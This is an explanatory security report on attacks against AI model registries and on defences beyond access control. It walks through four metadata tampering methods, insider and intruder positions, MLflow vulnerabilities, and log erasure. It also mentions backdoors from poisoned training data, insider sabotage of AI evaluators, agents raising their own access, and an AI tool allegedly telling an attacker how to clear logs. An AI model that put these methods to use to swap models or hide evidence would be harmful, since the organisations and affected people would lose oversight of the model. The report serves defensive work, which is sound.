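# Insider and software-exploit attacks on AI model registries, and defences beyond access control and logging

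## What does a model registry record, and what depends on it?

A model registry is the system an organisation uses to track its machine-learning models. It records which versions of a model exist, where their files are stored, how each version performed in testing, and which one the organisation has approved for use. For example, a lender that retrains its model for scoring loan applicants every month or two may have a dozen versions after a couple of years, some good, some discarded and one in service. Its staff and software both need a reliable way to tell these versions apart.

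*Model Lakes* (Pal, Bau and Miller, 2024) describes a model repository as a storage system and a registry as something that adds version control and structured metadata, meaning data about the models such as names, test results and origins. Most registries are private to one organisation. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) sums up what registries contribute to an AI system as "metadata and indirection". The indirection matters more for security. A program that needs the credit-scoring model requests it by name, and the registry translates the name into a version and the version into a file address. If someone alters the translation, the program runs a different model, even though every file of weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) is unchanged.

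### The four parts

MLflow, an open-source toolkit for managing machine-learning work, includes a registry that keeps metadata and model files in separate places. The metadata sits in what MLflow's *Architecture Overview* calls the "backend store", which can be an SQL database such as PostgreSQL, MySQL or SQLite. MLflow's older records of experiments could be kept in plain files, but according to MLflow's *Backend Stores* the registry needs a database. The model files sit in the artefact store, which is often cheap cloud storage such as Amazon S3. Weights are too large for the database, and programs read them less often than they read metadata.

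A server sits in front of both stores. It provides web pages for people and an API, a set of requests that other programs can send over the network, and it enforces MLflow's access rules. MLflow treats the server as optional for a lone developer, whose client software can read and write the database directly, and as essential for a team. The server is the usual route to the records, but they are rows in a database, so a person with a database login can reach them without going through it.

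The fourth part is the deployment system, which reads the registry, fetches the chosen artefact and puts it into service. It may be a nightly batch job, a web service that answers scoring requests, or a script that reconfigures such a service. Organisations often write this software themselves, and how much it checks before loading a model varies widely.

### One model, from training to production

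A training script logs each execution as what MLflow calls a run, which contains the code's settings ("params"), measured results ("metrics"), output files and any tags, which are free-form key-value labels. Under MLflow's *REST API*, the server refuses to change a param after the first write, adds new metric values alongside the old ones, and overwrites a tag whenever anyone writes to the same key.

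A person or the script itself then registers the model. Databricks, which hosts a managed version of MLflow's registry, documents the request in *Create Model Version*. The request can include the model's name, the source address of its files, the identifier of the run that produced them, and tags. The server assigns the next version number. In Databricks' software development kit, a new version starts with the status PENDING_REGISTRATION and changes to READY when the upload is complete. A deployment system can load only READY versions, but a version can be READY without anyone having approved the model.

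Registries usually record approval in a tag. In MLflow's example, the `validation_status` tag is "pending" during checks and "approved" once they are over. According to MLflow, tags serve to label and categorise versions, so a deployment system meant to use only approved versions has to read the tag and act on it. Some registries have a more formal approval process. One Databricks interface lets a reviewer approve or reject a request to move a version to a new stage, and lets a program post test results as a comment on the version.

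The last step is the alias, a movable name that points to one version. In MLflow, the address `models:/MyModel/1` always means version 1, while `models:/MyModel@champion` means whichever version currently has the alias "champion". To change the model in production, a team reassigns the alias. Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases* describes the same feature in Google's registry and compares it to a branch in Git, the version-control system.

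A deployment system that starts from the alias must find out which version the alias refers to and where that version's files are stored. Databricks' *Get Model Version Download Uri* documents a request that takes a model's name and version number and returns the address of the files. The system then fetches whatever is at that address and runs it.

How soon a moved alias takes effect depends on the deployment system. Databricks' guide to its hosted registry, *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog*, describes a batch job that loads the "Champion" version each time it runs, so it picks up a new champion at the next run without a code change. The guide also sketches a workflow that looks up the alias and tells a continuously running service which version to serve. In that setup, moving the alias has no effect until the workflow runs again.

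Sometimes a script moves the alias automatically. In *Deploy MLflow models as REST APIs*, a tutorial from the chip designer Arm, a script finds the registered version with the highest recorded accuracy and gives it the alias "production". The serving command then loads that version. When a run has several values for one metric, MLflow returns the one with the latest timestamp. Anyone able to log a new accuracy against an old run, higher than any other version's, could therefore make the script give that run's version the alias the next time it runs, without overwriting anything or changing the alias directly.

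### What the rows contain

MLflow's *Class ModelRegistry.ModelVersion* lists eighteen fields for a model version, including its name, number, source address, run identifier, creator, two timestamps, status, description, tags, and the aliases that point to it. None is a hash of the model's files. An organisation that wants to record one has to add it itself, most obviously as a tag.

MLflow's registry tables are built from short text and number fields, any of which one SQL statement can change. pkg.go.dev's *models* (2024), the documentation of a Go package that maps these tables, shows an alias as a single row with three columns: model name, alias and version number. No column records when the alias last moved, who moved it, or which version held it before. A version's tag is likewise one row for each key, so replacing "rejected" with "approved" removes the old value from the table. File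 addresses are plain text, in columns called `source` and `storage_location`. Later releases may have added columns.

Hugging Face's hub is the largest public collection of models. Pal and colleagues counted more than a million there in September 2024. Each model has a repository with a Git-like history instead of rows in a company database, and a program asks for a repository and a revision. In one piece of third-party Rust code documented on Docs.rs, the revision can be a branch, a tag or a commit, and the caller may leave it out.

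A branch, like an alias, can move. It moves every time someone adds to it, so a program that follows a branch runs whatever its maintainers last put there. A commit is one fixed state of the repository, and Git computes its identifier by hashing the content together with the identifiers of the commits before it. An MLflow version number is a label in a row and isn't computed from the content, so the row can come to describe a different file while the number stays the same.

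### Hashes, signatures, permissions and logs

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. The common function SHA-256 turns any file, whether a sentence or a hundred gigabytes of weights, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a second file with the same hash as a given file. A deployment system can therefore check a downloaded file by computing its hash and comparing it with the expected value. Some older functions are too weak for this. MLflow's API documentation mentions MD5 as a way to identify datasets, but researchers have known for two decades how to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. This weakness is harmless when the hash is only a label, but it makes MD5 unsafe for detecting tampering.

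Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can repeat a training run bit for bit, so even a matching strong hash doesn't show how the weights were produced. The check also depends on the expected hash being correct, and if that value is stored in the registry, anyone who can edit the registry can change it.

A digital signature addresses part of that problem. The signer has a secret private key and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from a piece of data, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to exactly that data. If even one character of the data changes, the check fails. Suppose the lender's head of model risk signs the sentence "version 12, with this hash, is approved". Someone who can edit the registry but lacks her private key cannot produce a valid signature on a different sentence. A valid signature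 shows that someone used her key on those words, but not whether she was the one who used it, whether she judged the model correctly, or whether she has since changed her mind. Databricks also uses the phrase "model signature" for a description of a model's inputs and outputs, which is unrelated and offers no protection against tampering.

Access control rules determine which accounts may do what. According to the Databricks guide, loading a model requires the EXECUTE privilege on it, moving an alias requires ownership of the registered model, and setting a tag requires either ownership or the APPLY_TAG privilege. The rules in open-source MLflow are still developing. Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* (2026) list finer permissions on runs and model versions, and the option to explicitly deny permissions to an account, for version 3.17.0 of 7 October 2026. Access control rules apply only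 to requests that pass through the software enforcing them. They are also based on the account and the action, so they can't take a user's motives into account.

An audit log is a chronological record of who did what and when, written by software as events happen. Most of the registry's own rows describe only the present. Once the "champion" alias has moved from version 12 to version 13, its row contains only 13, and a log is needed to find out that it used to contain 12 or who moved it. The log is also stored data, and some administrator usually has the right to write to it.

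### Four changes to a credit-scoring model

Suppose the lender's registry includes three versions of its model. Version 12 passed its tests, is approved and has the alias "champion". Version 13 is newer, but the reviewers rejected it because it turned down too many applicants who would have repaid. Version 9 was in service last year with proper approval, until the lender found that it scores people wrongly when the income field is blank. The staff replaced it but did not change its approval tag. The lender keeps a SHA-256 hash of each version's files in a second tag.

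| Version | Address of files | Recorded hash | Approval tag | Alias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | store/credit/9 | 5c07… | approved | |
| 12 | store/credit/12 | a41f… | approved | champion |
| 13 | store/credit/13 | e9b2… | rejected | |

The lender's deployment system makes checks that MLflow does not require. Each night, before scoring the day's applications, it looks up which version has the alias "champion" and stops unless that version's tag is "approved". It then looks up the version's address, downloads the files, and loads the model only if their hash matches the recorded one. A simpler system would follow the alias to the address and load the files there without either check.

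Each of the four changes below alters only metadata, so the weight files of versions 9, 12 and 13 would still match copies from the day of training. Looking at the weights would not help either because, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, nobody can infer a trained model's behaviour by inspecting its contents.

**Change A moves the alias "champion" from version 12 to version 13.** In MLflow this takes one call to `set_registered_model_alias`, with the model's name, the alias and the number 13, or a few clicks in the web interface. The simple deployment system loads version 13 that night and begins to refuse good applicants. The careful system finds the tag "rejected" and stops, so the lender has no scores in the morning and somebody will investigate. The hash check does not detect the change, because version 13's files match version 13's recorded hash.

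**Change B rewrites version 13's rejection as an approval.** Like change A, it takes one call, in this case to set a tag. Production doesn't change, because "champion" still points to version 12, so an attacker who stops at B may have to wait weeks. The damage comes when a release engineer who trusts the tag, or a script that promotes the newest approved version, picks 13. Combined with change A, B takes effect immediately, even in the careful system, whose approval check stopped A alone but now passes. The poor test results remain in the metrics of the run that produced version 13, and a reviewer's comment may be attached to the version, but only someone who doubts the tag has a reason to read them.

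**Change C points version 12 at another file and replaces its recorded hash to match.** The attacker can upload a substitute or use version 13's existing files, in which case version 12's row now contains the address `store/credit/13` and the hash e9b2…. The careful system finds that "champion" names version 12, the tag reads "approved", the download succeeds, and the hash of the download equals the recorded hash. It then loads the rejected model, while every screen shows version 12 in service.

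Change C has to alter both the address and the hash, because if only one changes, the downloaded files won't match the recorded hash and the system stops. The address is also harder to change than an alias or a tag. MLflow describes the source field as the address used when creating the version, and in one Databricks interface for existing versions, users can update only the comment. To make change C, an attacker will probably need to write to the database directly or find a flaw in the server. They also have to change whichever address column, `source` or `storage_location`, the server reads when a deployment system requests the files' location.

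Some organisations avoid aliases and configure their deployment system to request versions by number. This defeats A, because a request for version 12 doesn't depend on what "champion" points to. It doesn't stop C, which changes what the number 12 refers to.

**Change D moves the alias back to version 9.** The call is the same as in change A, with a different number, and the careful system has no advantage over the simple one. Version 9's tag reads "approved" because the lender did approve it. Its files are unchanged, so they match the original hash, and a signature from the day of its approval would still pass the check. Every statement in version 9's row is true, but the lender will misjudge each applicant who left the income field blank.

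If the staff had changed version 9's tag to "withdrawn" when they found the flaw, the approval check would have caught D, and the attacker would have had to rewrite that tag too. Many organisations would be reluctant to block old versions altogether. MLflow lists rollback to an earlier version among the benefits of a registry, and when a new model misbehaves, the engineer on duty is supposed to move "champion" to an older version. The alias row would look the same after this repair as after change D.

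## Who could alter the records, and what have insiders done?

The alias row doesn't show whether a change was a repair or an attack, so an organisation judging its exposure has to ask who can write to the registry, how, and whether the same person can also remove the evidence. Some of these people are insiders, who misuse legitimate access, and others use a software exploit, which takes advantage of a flaw in a program to do what its rules forbid.

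Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) assume in their threat model for *Atlas*, a design for recording how models are made, that either malicious insiders or outsiders exploiting vulnerable components could compromise a model hub. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, list "model repository or registry compromise" among the ways to poison a model already in service.

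### Five attackers

The table sorts possible attackers on the lender's registry by the access they start with.

| Attacker | What they hold | Changes they can make | Traces they can also reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | An account that can log runs and register versions | None directly; A or D by way of a script that promotes on recorded accuracy | None, though the log attributes the alias move to the script |
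| Release engineer | Ownership of the registered model, usually with approval rights | A, B, D | Old alias and tag values, which new ones replace; not the server's log |
| Database administrator | A database login that can write to the registry's tables | A, B, C, D | Every row, including timestamps, and any log in the same database |
| Intruder on the registry server | Control of the server process and the passwords it uses | A, B, C, D, and false answers that change no row | The server's own log, as the server writes it |
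| Holder of a stolen cloud credential | Whatever the credential opens, often only the file store | None with the file store alone; all four if it also controls a cloud-hosted database | Stored files, and logs archived where the credential can write |

The ordinary user might be a data scientist on the credit team. If the lender has set its permissions carefully, the server refuses this person's requests to move "champion" or edit an approval tag. But if the lender uses a promotion script like the one in Arm's tutorial, the user can still move the alias indirectly by logging a false accuracy. The careful deployment system accepts the result if the false figure is for version 9 (change D) but stops it if the figure is for version 13 (change A). In both cases the server's log shows the script moving the alias, so an investigator would have to check the metrics, where the false accuracy is recorded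 next to the true one.

A release engineer can alter the records using ordinary permissions. Under Databricks' rules, anyone who can move an alias can also set tags, so the person who puts a version into service can also write its approval and can make changes A and B in two calls. Change C is harder through the ordinary interfaces, but the engineer can get much the same result by registering a file they choose as version 14, tagging it "approved" with a matching hash and moving the alias to it, though this leaves a new version in plain view. The server logs each of these calls under the engineer's name, but they don't stand out because moving aliases and setting tags is the engineer's job, and a log entry for change D looks the same as one for an emergency repair.

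The database administrator can edit the records directly, without going through the server. Changes A, B and D each take one SQL statement that updates one row, and change C takes two, one for the address and one for the hash tag. The server's rules don't apply to these edits, so the administrator can even replace version 13's poor test results, whereas the server would only add new figures beside them. The server never receives these statements, so it doesn't log them. If the organisation keeps its audit log as a table in the same database, the administrator can edit that as well. The only evidence left is then outside the database, in old backups or the deployment system's own record of which files it loaded on which night. To use a substitute model instead of version 13's existing files, the administrator also needs somewhere to store it that the deployment system can read.

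An intruder on the registry server has usually exploited a flaw in its software. The server holds a database password because it has to write to the database, and in many installations it also holds a credential for the file store. With both, the intruder can make all four changes. They can also leave the database unchanged and make the server return false answers. When the deployment system asks for "champion", the server returns version 13's address, version 13's hash and the word "approved", while a reviewer who opens the web page sees version 12. A database administrator who inspects the tables finds every row correct. The intruder can also stop the server from logging or make it log actions under a colleague's name, although they may be unable to alter entries that the server has already sent to another machine.

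Some flaws give less control. A flaw that only lets a caller skip the login may leave an outsider with roughly the release engineer's access, but not identified by name. A flaw that exposes a configuration file may disclose the database password, which would give the outsider the administrator's route to the records.

A stolen cloud credential that opens only the file store allows none of the four changes, since all of them alter metadata. It does let the thief overwrite the files at `store/credit/12`. The simple deployment system would load the replacement, and the careful one would stop because the new hash isn't a41f…. If the credential also gives administrative control of a database that the cloud provider hosts, the thief may be able to reset the database password and log in. They might also restore the whole database from a backup made last year, when version 9 was champion. The restored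 rows would agree with each other because all of them were true when the backup was made, but versions 12 and 13 would be missing from the registry, and the staff would probably notice.

One person can hold several of these positions, and people in different positions can work together. In a small company, the release engineer may also be the database administrator. A release engineer who wants to replace a file in the store can work with an outsider who has stolen a storage key.

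### Accounts that belong to no person

Software makes many of the changes to a registry. A nightly training job registers versions, a promotion script moves aliases, and a build system, which automatically tests and releases an organisation's software, may do both. Each logs in with a service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person, and has the rights its tasks need. The promotion script needs the release engineer's rights, and a build system that also updates the database's structure may need a database login as powerful as the administrator's.

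Anyone who can edit a program that runs under a service account can use that account's rights. If twenty data scientists can edit the promotion script, and nobody has to review their edits, all twenty can move the "champion" label, even if the registry's permission page doesn't list them. The log will show the service account's name, so to connect the action to a person, an investigator needs the script's history, and a script that runs from a shared folder may have none. A departing employee who has copied the account's password can also keep using it until somebody changes it.

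AI agents are starting to hold such accounts. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2026), Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues ask AI developers to report whether their models can run commands or modify code, with what privileges, and whether the models can raise their own access without a person's help. They also ask how far AI takes part in "deployment gating", the decisions about which models go into service. An agent that updates the registry has the powers the table lists for its type of account, and anyone who can influence its instructions has a way to use those powers.

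### What an attacker may want

Substituting a model is the most obvious goal. An employee of the lender who works with a fraud ring could want a model that approves a certain kind of false application. Changes A and B together, or change C alone, would put that model into service. At an AI developer, the substituted model might not be one that customers use. Delaney and colleagues describe sabotage in which an insider corrupts the AI evaluators that help to train later models. If the training code finds its evaluator through a registry alias, an insider could do this by moving that alias.

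An attacker can commit the same fraud with less work by rolling back to an older version. They don't have to make a new file and only need to know of a flaw that the lender has already found and documented. For example, if version 9 mistakenly favours applicants who leave the income field blank, the fraud ring can leave it blank once that version is restored.

People may fake an approval or a test result without wanting to harm anyone. An engineer under deadline, convinced that the reviewers were wrong about version 13, might change "rejected" to "approved" and intend to sort out the paperwork later. The resulting row is the same as after a malicious change B. Defences that depend on spotting bad intent will miss this engineer, but a rule requiring a second person's approval would stop both the engineer and a saboteur.

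An attacker who wants to show different records to different readers must sit between the records and the readers, in practice on the server or the network. The attacker does this to delay discovery. For example, reviewers still see version 12 while the deployment system receives version 13.

Destroying evidence usually supports one of the other aims. Wiping a whole log leaves a gap that alerts defenders. Changing one name in one entry is harder to notice, so someone who wants a substitute model to stay in service for months has good reason to prefer it.

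### What lies outside

Some attacks on a model don't require a false record. Suppose an attacker poisons the training data so that version 14 behaves well in every test and misbehaves only when an application contains a certain phrase. This hidden trigger is called a backdoor. The lender trains, tests, approves and registers version 14 honestly. The address, hash, test results and approval are all accurate, so protecting the registry only ensures that the lender deploys the same backdoored model it approved. To find the backdoor, the lender needs testing and control over training data.

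Stealing model weights is a separate problem from altering registry records, because a thief only needs to read files. Attacks through the text that users send to a running model are also separate. Someone who controls the machine that runs the model can load any file without touching the registry, so defences against them have to be on that machine.

### Grok's instructions, 2025

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Like most chatbots, it works from a system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. According to an xAI statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began to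 bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about other subjects, including baseball and the renaming of a streaming service (Newsday, 2025). When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent it a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?", it replied about farm attacks.

xAI said that the change had "circumvented" its existing code review for prompts. It promised to publish the system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and to staff a monitoring team around the clock. It also reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

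VentureBeat noted that xAI gave no names and no technical detail about how the change got past its review. xAI's statement mentioned employees only in the remedy it promised, though Newsday attributed the change to an employee. The phrase "rogue employee" came from Grok, in reply to a user, and a chatbot's account of its operator's internal affairs is not evidence. "Circumvented" could mean that somebody edited the live text directly, approved their own change, or used an emergency procedure, and each would need a different fix.

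Someone had made a similar change in February 2025, altering Grok's instructions so that it would censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. According to Newsday, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said at the time that an employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. If he was right, xAI had learned three months before the May incident that one employee acting alone could change what Grok told the public.

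The May case is close to change A. Nobody needed to change Grok's weights, because the production system follows instructions in a separate piece of text, much as the lender's deployment system reads an alias. The organisation had a review process, but the live system accepted text that had not been through it. The person was most likely in the position of the release engineer in the table, or had found a way into it.

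The change to Grok's prompt differs from a registry attack mainly in how easily people could see the result. Grok gave its odd answers in public, users noticed within hours, and xAI published an explanation late the next day. If the lender's model starts to refuse a few more good applicants, each of them sees only one refusal and has nothing to compare it with. An engineer can also read an altered prompt and see what is wrong, which isn't possible with a file of weights. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders read the official text and its history, but it can't prove to them that the live system uses that text.

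### The Akhter brothers, 2025 and 2026

The twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a Washington contractor that supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* (Sims) names the company as Opexus and reports that it fired them on a video call after discovering that both had pleaded guilty to hacking offences in 2015. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives the prosecutors' account of what followed on 18 February 2025.

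At about 4:50 p.m. the company disabled Sohaib's Windows account and network connection but left Muneeb's access in place. Five minutes later both tried to get in, and Muneeb succeeded. At 4:56 he opened an agency's database, blocked other users from connecting or making changes, and deleted it. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases, including a production database of the Department of Homeland Security.

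At 4:59, three minutes after the first deletion, Muneeb allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs from SQL servers after deleting databases. At 5:44 he allegedly asked how to clear all event and application logs from Windows Server 2012. The indictment alleges in general terms that the brothers deleted event logs, but its dated list of acts includes only the two questions and no log deletion. Three days later, prosecutors say, a co-conspirator reinstalled the operating systems on both men's company laptops. Some records evidently survived, because prosecutors could still date the events to the minute, but the indictment does not identify them.

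A grand jury first indicted the brothers on 13 November 2025, according to the Justice Department, and the superseding indictment followed in January 2026. A federal jury has since convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and password trafficking. The Justice Department said he would be sentenced on 9 September 2026 and faced a maximum of 21 years in prison. Muneeb signed a plea deal and then, Sims reports, began writing letters from prison to try to withdraw it.

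Muneeb's alleged acts match the database administrator's row, except that he had already lost his job. He allegedly sent commands straight to the databases, bypassing any rules in the software that agencies used to view their records. Prosecutors say he then turned his attention to the logs. The indictment alleges that when the brothers did not know the necessary commands, they asked an AI tool. If that is true, someone with an administrator's login doesn't need an administrator's skill, and an organisation should count everyone who holds such a login as able to alter the records, even those it thinks lack the skill.

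Prosecutors allege that Muneeb copied about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network and used them in 2025 to get into people's email, airline and hotel accounts. These passwords belonged to members of the public, but the case is relevant to the cloud credential row because a copied service-account password would work in the same way. Closing an employee's own account does not disable other credentials the employee has taken.

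Deletion differs from change C mainly in that it is noticed quickly. An agency discovers that its database is gone when staff next try to use it, and a lender whose registry tables were deleted would have no scores in the morning. Change C does its damage only if everything keeps working. The brothers apparently wanted to hurt the company, which doesn't require subtlety. Someone paid to keep a faulty model in service would leave the tables in place and alter two rows.

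### Why a registry case might stay hidden

Neither case involved a model registry. Both became public because of their effects, which millions of people could see on X in one case and government agencies suffered in the other. The effects of an altered alias are harder to see. The lender might notice after some months that more borrowers were defaulting, find the "champion" alias on version 9, and conclude that somebody had forgotten to move it back after a repair. If it did uncover an attack, it might well deal with the employee privately. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, as Delaney and colleagues note, but it does not cover a lender with a credit-scoring model.

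The lack of published registry cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody carries out such attacks, and no evidence that they are common. The two cases show only that people with the kinds of access in the table have used it against their employers' rules, at an AI company and at a database host, and that both employers had a control that should have stopped them but did not work.

### What developers say about their defences

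The large AI developers accept that insiders pose a threat. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy on severe risks, calls for safeguards against malicious actors inside and outside the company. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further, requiring its signatories to protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves.

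Anthropic has been the most specific about what it cannot yet do. Delaney and colleagues quote its Risk Report of February 2026, which places sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3, one of the levels on Anthropic's scale of safeguards, because "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved." These insiders include people working with a state's intelligence service. ASL-3 may well cover a disgruntled engineer, so the exclusion doesn't mean that such a person could easily alter Anthropic's records. But as of early 2026, one of the best-funded companies in the field did not claim to be able to stop a capable and well-supported insider. A lender with a few security staff should assume that it can't stop one either.

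The law requires less than these statements might suggest. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which has nearly the same text, require frontier developers to describe how they manage risks and to follow their own plans. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. They propose a fuller report, organised around an insider's means, motive and opportunity. The motive section would cover background checks, past security violations and how the company handles staff who cause concern, though they concede that even excellent vetting won't catch every foreign agent. Vetting may also miss a public criminal record, as the Akhter case shows. Opexus said it had made extensive checks before hiring the brothers.

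Registry defences limit an insider's opportunity. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to describe their logging, any software that looks for unusual patterns of use, and the mechanisms that prevent unauthorised changes to models, including multi-party authorisation, which requires several people to agree to a sensitive operation. They also want tests in which security specialists play an insider who has a state's help. They recommend sending all this to regulators in confidence, because a public description of the defences would help an insider get around them. This precaution is sensible, but it means customers and outside researchers cannot compare companies' protections and have to rely on general statements like those above.

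Their most practical request is for a count of the people who hold each kind of access, such as the rights to query a model, fine-tune it or reach its weights. Their examples leave out the right to change the registry's records, although whoever holds it can decide which weights go into service. Suppose the lender made such a count for "champion". Its registry lists three release engineers as owners of the model. Two database administrators can write to the tables, four cloud administrators can reset the database password, and twenty data scientists can edit the promotion script. If no one appears twice, 29 people can change the model that scores tomorrow's applicants, but the registry's permission page shows only three.

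## Which software flaws have exposed registries to attack?

The count of 29 people is valid only if the registry's software enforces its rules. A flaw in that software can give an ordinary user the powers of a release engineer or a database administrator, and some flaws give those powers to an outsider who can reach the server over a network.

Most of the documented cases involve MLflow, partly because anyone can read its code and the bug-bounty site huntr rewards people who find flaws in it. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package*, a running list of MLflow's published security problems, had seventeen entries for 2026 by late June. This count is poor evidence that MLflow is less safe than a closed registry, because outsiders have less chance of finding a closed registry's flaws. Most published flaws have a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE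 maintains, and many have a severity score from 0 to 10.

Before acting on a request, a registry server should check who the caller is and whether that account may perform the requested action on that object. If the request contains a file address, the server should also check that it may open files there, and if the request makes it contact another machine, it should check which machine that is. In each of the four flaws below, one of these checks was missing or incomplete.

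| Flaw | Check that failed | Access the attacker needs | Affected versions | First fixed release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2651 | Whether this account may overwrite this file | Any account | Up to 3.10.1 | 3.11.0 |
| CVE-2026-2652 | Whether the caller has logged in | A network connection | Up to 3.9.0 | 3.10.0 |
| CVE-2026-2614 | Whether a model's files may come from this address | A network connection | Up to 3.9.0 | 3.10.0 |
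| CVE-2026-64849 | Whether the server may contact this machine | A network connection, or any account if the login is on | From 3.3.0 until 3.15.0 | 3.15.0 |

MLflow 3.17.0 was released after all four fixes, but an organisation that installed MLflow a year ago and has not updated it has all four flaws.

### Uploads without a permission check

Weights can run to many gigabytes, so client programs usually upload them in parts and ask the server to join them. MLflow has separate endpoints (server addresses that each accept one kind of request) for these multipart uploads. Operators can run MLflow in a mode where the server passes files between users and the artefact store, so users don't need storage passwords. In that mode the server writes to the store with its own credential, and only the server's code decides which user may write where.

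MLflow's authorization checks did not cover its multipart endpoints, according to MITRE's *Missing Authorization Validation in mlflow/mlflow* (2026), the catalogue record of 25 May for CVE-2026-2651. Anyone with an ordinary account could overwrite other users' artefacts. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0. In the record, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, notes that a working demonstration exists but reports no attacks.

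At the lender, a data scientist with no rights over the credit-scoring model could have replaced the files at `store/credit/12`, just as the thief with a storage credential could. Only the hash check would have stopped the replacements from being put into service.

A replaced file can do worse than score applicants badly, because several common model formats, including Python's pickle, can carry instructions that a computer executes while loading the file. MITRE lists this among the consequences. GitLab has eight entries from 2024 in which a malicious uploaded model runs code on the machine of whoever uses it, for model types that include PyTorch, TensorFlow and scikit-learn. Each entry applies to some old release "or newer", which suggests that the danger comes from the formats and that no single patch will remove it. If a reviewer at the lender opens version 12 in a notebook, without the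 hash check that the nightly job makes, the attacker could gain access to everything the reviewer's account can reach.

The hash check also has to cover the exact file that the program loads. NVD (2026), the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw, CVE-2026-4137, in the temporary folders that MLflow creates, some of them for downloaded models. Before version 3.11.0, MLflow set these folders' permissions so loosely that other users of the same machine could write to them. Someone with an account on the lender's scoring machine might therefore swap the file after the deployment system had checked its hash but before it loaded the model. MLflow had already repaired a flaw of this kind, but only in part. A deployment system can avoid the problem by reading the file into memory, hashing that copy and loading the model from it.

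The record for CVE-2026-2651 lists every version up to 3.10.1.dev0 as affected but inconsistently gives the earlier 3.10.0 as the fix. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2220* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists both 3.10.0 and 3.10.1 as affected and gives the first pre-release of 3.11.0 as the fix. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) also gives a pre-release of 3.11.0 as the fix, and OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) gives 3.10.1 as the last affected version. These databases may have copied from one another, but a fix in 3.11.0, unlike one in 3.10.0, is consistent with the upper limit in the original record. An operator who stopped at 3.10.0 probably still has the flaw and should move to 3.11.0 or later.

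MLflow's developers have left out the same check elsewhere. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national incident-response team, coordinated the disclosure of CVE-2026-33866, which let a user download saved models from an experiment they had no permission to see. According to Action1's *CVE-2026-69148*, version 3.15.0 fixed a similar flaw that let a logged-in user fetch files from another user's artefact directory. GitLab records that before version 2.10.1, users who had only the right to edit an experiment could delete any artefact. An administrator sets a permission once, but the developers have to enforce it separately in the code for uploading, downloading and deleting, and again whenever they add a route.

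### A login that covers only some routes

MLflow's login is optional, and CVE-2026-2652 affected servers whose operators had turned it on with the basic-auth module, which asks callers for a name and password. MLflow had built some newer routes with FastAPI, a Python toolkit for web services. In one server configuration, the code that enforced the login on those routes covered only addresses beginning with `/gateway/`. GitLab names two groups of routes that the code left open. One manages jobs, which are tasks the server runs in the background, and the other receives traces, which are step-by-step records of what a model or agent did. A caller could submit and cancel jobs and read their results without logging in.

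CVE-2026-0545 covers the most serious risk from the same job routes. If the operator has turned on job execution and permitted at least one job function, anyone who can reach the server can start that job without a password. A job that calculates statistics would let an attacker do little more than waste computing time, but one that runs commands with broad permissions could give them control of the server. The CVE description gives "the latest version" as the only upper limit on affected versions, so operators who don't need jobs are safer leaving job execution off than relying on a version number.

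An operator who tested the login in a web browser would have found nothing wrong, because the pages and the older routes all required a password. Finding the gap requires listing every route and trying to call each one without logging in.

In other cases login was required but easy to get past. GitLab lists a flaw in which MLflow's configuration file contained a default username and password, so anyone who knew them could log in as the administrator and run code. In version 2.18 an administrator could create an account with no password, which MLflow fixed in 2.19.0. An attacker who gets in this way is using a valid account, so the permission rules and the server's log treat every request as the account owner's.

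### A model's source address

The registry server sometimes opens a model version's source address, for example to send a reviewer the files. If the server accepted any address, a caller could register a "model" whose source is a folder on the server's own disk and then request the files in it. The server therefore has to check the address when a caller registers a version.

CVE-2026-2614 came from an exception to that check. MLflow's registry also stores prompts for language models, as versions with a special tag. The server skipped the address check for any version with this tag, presumably because a prompt is text and has no model files to fetch. But the part of the server that sends out files ignored the tag, so a caller could register a version as a prompt, give it an address on the server's disk and download what was there as if it were a model. GitLab lists 3.10.0 as the fixed version,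 and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2614* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates the CVE's publication to 11 May 2026.

This attacker can only read files, but those files may include the database password, which the attacker could use if they can also reach the database over the network. Some small teams keep their registry in SQLite, which stores a whole database as one file. The attacker could download that file and learn which old versions the team had approved and later regretted, which is the information needed to plan change D.

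In CVE-2025-11201, when a caller created a model, the registry server used a path from the request in its own file operations without checking it properly. According to GitLab, this let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. Database permissions don't stop such an attacker, because they use the server's own login.

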